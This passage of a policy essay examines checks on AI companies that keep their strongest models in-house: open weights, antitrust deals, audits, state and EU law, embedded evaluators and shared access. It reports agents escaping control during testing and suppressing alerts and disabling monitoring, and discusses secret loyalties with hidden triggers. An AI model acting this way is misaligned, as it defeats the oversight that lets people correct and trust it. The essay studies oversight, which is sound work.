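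Greenblatt thinks open releases probably become harmful once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. He is less certain about models that speed up the development of new biological weapons. His case for tolerating open weights therefore stops applying at about the capability level where automated research might give a company a decisive advantage.

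### Waiting for the first disaster

Alexander also advises against campaigning for a ban, but mainly because he expects governments to impose one without help. He thinks voters resent preparing for a threat but demand action after the first serious harm. He predicts that criminals will use open models to do billions of dollars' worth of damage, or somebody will use one to make a small biological attack slightly worse, and the government will panic. Until then, he would rather let supporters of open models try to prove him wrong than use political influence on a fight he expects to lose.

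His argument depends on a small disaster coming before a huge one. He says AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective. But such attacks are rare, and he accepts that there may be no attempt between those two points.

Going from twice as effective to about 1,000 times as effective takes nine doublings. If noticeable attempts happen at random at a rate of *r* a year, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*).

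| Time for effectiveness to double | Length of the interval | No attempt, at one every two years | No attempt, at two a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 3 years | 22% | 0.2% |
| One month | 9 months | 69% | 22% |

Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent, which would help, and he thinks hacking alone will probably get the government's attention first. That seems likely, since cyberattacks are already common. It is less clear whether people would respond to a cyberattack by restricting models that help with biology. In Greenblatt's scenario, the pandemic could be the first AI-assisted attack that everyone notices.

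A ban would also leave existing copies in circulation, including those held by criminals. Law-abiding users would stop getting better models while closed developers could continue to improve their own, so the gap between outsiders and the leading companies would grow from the day of the ban. Alexander himself thinks that without open weights, people have fewer and harder ways to stay independent of AI companies. If his prediction is right, anyone relying on open weights to check power should have another check ready before the first disaster.

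### Antitrust protection in exchange for weights

In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose getting more American open-weight models by making their release a condition of antitrust protection. Frontier developers want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation. Those that claimed it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

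The schedule would be useful because American releases are voluntary and irregular, so businesses cannot plan around them. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. Regular American releases would lower prices and reduce dependence on suppliers subject to Chinese law.

The three scholars admit that the range of suitable models is narrow. A release must be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and not so revealing that rivals can copy the developer's best work. Suppose the best Chinese open model scores 57 on some scale, evaluators permit anything up to 60, and the American developer's best model scores 75. The developer can publish a model that scores 59. Once a Chinese company publishes one that scores 61, no American release can beat it and stay within the limit.

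The evaluations would also have to improve. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one met all four of the standards the paper proposed, while most met none.

Under the trade, outsiders would get no weights above the threshold. In the example, they would get nothing between 60 and 75, where the developer has its exclusive advantage. The Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* describes the aim as wider competition "beneath the frontier". *Position* (2025) proposes that developers release a small "analog" of each frontier model after a delay. This proposal has the same limit, because researchers could learn something about the larger model from its analog but could not match the larger model's abilities.

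The antitrust protection might even weaken competition between closed developers, the main check on power that remains at the frontier. Companies could share information about attacks without competing less. But *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that in September Amodei asked for a waiver that would let competitors discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Such limits could make AI safer, but could also protect the companies that set them from competition. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

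Ferguson's colleagues at the Justice Department think existing law already allows some cooperation on safety. If they are right, developers have less reason to accept a duty to publish in return for protection. But Just Security reports that company lawyers still find the law too unclear to approve such cooperation, so the offer of protection probably has some value.

A schedule could eventually cover models that companies withhold today, if better defences let those models pass a later evaluation. Outsiders might then get weights as capable as Mythos Preview's, but Anthropic would have been using stronger models for some time.

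## Audits, laws and shared access: checks on companies that hold withheld models

If no open-weight model matches the models that Anthropic and OpenAI withhold, something else has to limit what those companies do with them. By December 2026 the main candidates were a voluntary accord with the White House, three state laws, the European Union's AI Act, and outside evaluators working inside the companies. Most cover at least part of a developer's internal use, but they focus on models that misbehave and on outsiders who misuse them. None directly addresses company leaders who use an obedient model to gain power or to help an ally keep it.

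| Check | Internal use | Misuse of power by the holder | Who can enforce it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Covers training and deployment | Not mentioned | Nobody outside the company | Signed 29 September 2026; auditors due by 31 December, minimum controls by 31 January 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for catastrophic risks | Only if it causes a catastrophe of a listed kind | State attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
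| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | State attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As far as its audits extend | A transparency law, like the other two | The state | Audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Little, unless the model is also on the EU market | Partly, through rules on manipulation | European Commission | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
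| Evaluators at Anthropic | Yes, with exceptions | Not their main task, but they might notice it | Nobody, though METR can publish | October 2026 |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Selected parts | Outside their announced tasks | Nobody, though they can publish within agreed limits | November 2026 |

### An accord about unintended behaviour

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page accord that President Trump signed with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each company promised four layers of control: monitoring of its models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

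The accord's monitoring begins well before a model's release, because it applies "during training and deployment", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). It covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Companies must also ensure that models do not enter technical systems "in unintended ways", but the accord does not clearly forbid a break-in ordered by a company's chief executive, because that would be intended.

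Each company also chooses its own examiner. The accord doesn't set up a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. It has no formal enforcement mechanism either, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum controls in place a month later. They only "will aim to" hold the board committee's first review by 31 January. That is the softest deadline, although the committee is the only layer that could overrule a chief executive. The committee would also be weak at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg can outvote all the other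 shareholders.

A voluntary promise can still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and it might find it easy to pursue a company that advertised audits it had not undergone. But the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice-chair of the government's Super Intelligence Force, which is considering how existing liability law applies to AI. He would be unlikely to investigate a company for helping the administration he works for.

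### What state laws count as a catastrophe

California's SB 53 contains the clearest legal duty on internal use. A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also summarize its assessments of those risks for the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

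However, the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition probably wouldn't cover a stolen election in which nobody died, and it might not cover a cyberattack that managers closely supervised. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

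New York's RAISE Act follows a similar approach and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits from 2028. The audits could reveal that a company had broken its own framework, but they may not help if the framework contains little about power.

Many provisions of the California and New York laws apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare. OpenAI and Anthropic far exceed that threshold. But revenue is a poor measure of the danger from a withheld model, because a well-funded laboratory that used its model only internally might have no revenue.

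The federal government may also try to overturn state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge them and told officials to consider withholding some broadband and other grants from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order*.

California is using older law to challenge how an AI company tests its models internally. On 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and the testing that led to it. He relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He alleges, in part, that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive.

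Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, investigators used a subpoena to uncover about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

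Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents once each, the total would be $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI, although a court could count violations differently. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, which are much more serious remedies. A court order could bind OpenAI's leaders in a way their own policies do not. But this case concerns models that disobeyed, and a similar case would be harder to bring if the model had followed its instructions.

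### Europe and the gate at release

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have the strictest duties for models with systemic risk, and a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

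The European rules come closer to covering political power than the American ones do. Their accompanying code of practice includes harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess, which could cover a model that targeted millions of voters with deceptive messages. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet European requirements.

But the duties generally apply to models on the EU market. A company that sells one model in Europe and keeps a stronger one for its staff in San Francisco may owe the Commission little information about the stronger model. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

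American proposals for government testing have a similar gap. Voluntary government reviews take place before release, and Trump's June 2026 order made them shorter than the 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). That month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* contrasted the speed of AI with the slowness of political institutions. He wanted mandatory outside testing in four areas, including automated research, and an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, The Decoder reports. He compared this to aircraft inspections, which take place before the aircraft ship. Such a law would also have to cover internal use, because a model that never ships would otherwise go uninspected.

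### Six evaluators and 54,000 tasks

Outside evaluators can see a model before anyone decides whether to release it. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what was removed. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

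This is the most promising existing check on internal use, but METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Withholding the first two is normal commercial practice, but it would also hide much of the evidence if the customer were a government ministry and the company's lawyers had arranged the work.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervisors who work permanently inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because banks get large teams with decades of established procedure. The volume of material supports his view, since OpenAI's comparison of Astra with its predecessor alone involved more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Six people each reading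 20 transcripts a day would need 450 working days to read that many.

Evaluators will therefore have to use AI to search the records. METR and Redwood Research did this when they spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack. They warned that their AI agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An evaluator that uses the company's own model for the search also has to trust the model it is investigating.

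OpenAI's programme is narrower. Altman had promised employee-like access in September, and on 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether selected models, including unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it.
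- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, in a pilot that lasts six weeks according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that nobody in the programme can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen access over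 time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme does not keep Altman's promise.

Paying evaluators creates a further problem. Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first named evaluator, although the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A levy on developers, paid through an independent fund, could keep evaluators funded without letting each company choose who gets the money.

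### Rules against secret loyalties

Apollo will look for models that work against their developers' intentions. A secret loyalty is hard to audit this way, because a model that a chief executive has trained to favour him is doing what its most senior developer intended. The evaluator needs another standard to compare the model with, such as a published description of whom it should obey and what it must refuse.

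A useful rule could require developers to publish that description, log every change to training data and instructions, and have people from separate teams approve the changes. Outsiders could then check the log against the description and test the model in situations where a hidden loyalty would show, for example by asking it to investigate its own company's leaders. Goodfire's methods, which examine a model's internal workings during training, might also help. None of these tests can prove that a loyalty is absent, because whoever planted it may have chosen a trigger that testers never try.

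The logs need protection too. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Copies held by an outside body would make it harder for a model or an executive to alter the record.

### Sharing access instead of weights

Shared access would let outsiders use a model, not just inspect it as audits do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that regulators, not developers, decide who may use each level of AI. Vetted organisations would use the strongest models through a hosted service, with identity checks, complete logs and revocable access. Auditors and testers would have their own class of access at every level above the most basic.

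MAIAM is mainly designed to stop dangerous users. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson and colleagues, recommends shared access partly to prevent a small group from having sole access to powerful AI. This aim calls for a different list of users.

| User | What it could do with the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A legislature | Examine how the executive uses AI, and draft its own plans | The governing party may control it |
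| Courts | Analyse complex evidence without relying on either side's experts | Someone has to bring a case first |
| Opposition parties | Look for manipulation of rolls, districts or public messages | They might misuse it themselves |
| Allied states | Keep a capable copy beyond the reach of the country's police | They have interests of their own |
| Independent researchers | Search for hidden loyalties and dangerous abilities | They depend on access and funding |

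Hosted access, unlike a download, comes with the computing power needed to run the model, so a parliamentary committee could use a very large model on the day it received an account. The developer could also keep its safeguards against biological weapons while letting the committee make full use of the model to analyse documents.

The drawback of complete logs is surveillance. They help an investigator find a terrorist, but they would also reveal what an opposition party was researching. A regulator that answers to the president should not be able to read them. One solution is to encrypt the logs and release them only when a court approves, which preserves evidence of misuse without letting the government routinely monitor its opponents' work.

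### Employees and rivals

Employees are better placed than auditors to understand what a project is for. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. It mainly covers those whose job is to manage critical safety risks, so an engineer on a government contract might not qualify.

Company policies are sometimes broader. OpenAI promises in its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) to protect people who raise concerns in good faith. It also acknowledges their right to contact government agencies, including California's attorney general. According to an undated review by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, OpenAI and Anthropic had published whistleblowing policies, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not.

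A dispute in October may have made some staff less willing to rely on such promises. OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and frightened staff tell evaluators less, whoever is right about the dismissals. A legal right for staff to talk to approved evaluators without management's permission would help.

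Rival developers may also check one another's power, without a government having to arrange it. As long as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models of similar strength, a person harmed by one company can turn to another for help. A competitor can also hire a dissenting employee or recognise the work of a model like its own.

Competition does not guarantee that a rival company will help the president's opponents, though. The same government may be every company's customer and regulator, so a rival might offer the president a better model instead. Competition also depends on the companies having similarly capable models, and automated research might let one company pull far ahead.

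### An election and an unreleased model

Suppose a president expects to lose an election in eight weeks. The head of an AI company agrees to help, and four employees give an unreleased model these tasks:

1. Find voter registrations in opposition districts that officials could plausibly challenge.
2. Write a different persuasive message for each of ten million voters.
3. Draft orders and legal arguments for delaying the count in close states.
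4. Break into the opposition's network and copy its plans.

The fourth task is a crime. Parts of the others may be lawful, and the model obeys every instruction.

| Check | Would it notice? | Could it stop the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| The company's monitors | Perhaps the break-in | Only if management allows it |
| An auditor under the accord | Probably not, since the model behaves as intended | No |
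| An embedded evaluator | Perhaps, unless the work counts as customer data or legal advice | No, but it could publish |
| SB 53's reports on internal use | Probably not | Not by themselves |
| The European Commission | Probably not, if the model is not on its market | No |
| An employee | Yes, if one of the four objects or someone else finds out | By refusing, or by giving evidence to others |
| A rival company | Only the effects | It could help the opposition respond |
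| A court | Only once someone brings evidence | Yes, if officials obey its orders |

No single check can both expose the plan and provide the authority to stop it. An insider has to pass evidence to a journalist, an evaluator or a state attorney general. That person has to persuade a judge, and officials have to carry out the judge's order. A president who controls the federal agencies could block several of those steps, so a separately elected state attorney general is more useful than the FTC.

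The first step becomes harder as AI replaces staff. If each person who knows about the plan has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.95^*n* for *n* people, which is 87% for 40 people and 19% for four. The real chances are not independent, since one dismissal can silence a whole office, but a report is still less likely when fewer people know. Requiring more people to approve unusual uses of a powerful model would restore some of the protection that a large staff provided.

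Time is also short. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and California sued almost 17 weeks later. The plotters need only about half that time. A judge can issue an emergency order within days, but only with good evidence. An evaluator who already has the logs and a legal duty to report suspected crimes to a court could save most of those weeks. None of the American arrangements in the first table clearly gives an evaluator such a duty.

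### When the state itself needs a check

Supporters of open weights can object that these remedies all depend on institutions the president might control. The US government could cut off an opposition party's account as it cut off Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, perhaps by claiming a security threat, and the party would lose the model when it most needed it. The government couldn't cut off a model the party had already downloaded in this way. This is a serious objection to any scheme in which one regulator grants and withdraws access.

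In the example, though, weights would solve only part of the opposition's problem. The opposition would need dozens of accelerators to run a model the size of Kimi K3, probably rented from a cloud company that the government could threaten. Even if it ran the model and uncovered the whole plan, it could not compel the company to hand over records or order officials to count the votes, whereas a court can do both.

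Open models would still be worth having. Checking whether officials had challenged registrations unfairly does not require a frontier model, and an open model several months old might do it well on a few rented chips. But it would do much less to stop a stronger model from breaking into the opposition's network.

Shared access could also be made harder to revoke. For example, the legislature, the courts, the opposition, an allied state and the developer could each hold one of five keys, with four needed to end a user's access. A president who controlled the legislature and the developer would still need two more keys. But the keyholders might also be slow to cut off a user who was planning an attack, so the developer would need the power to suspend access for a day or two while they decided. The allied state would also have to host a working copy of the model, because otherwise soldiers could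 end access by switching off the only data centre.
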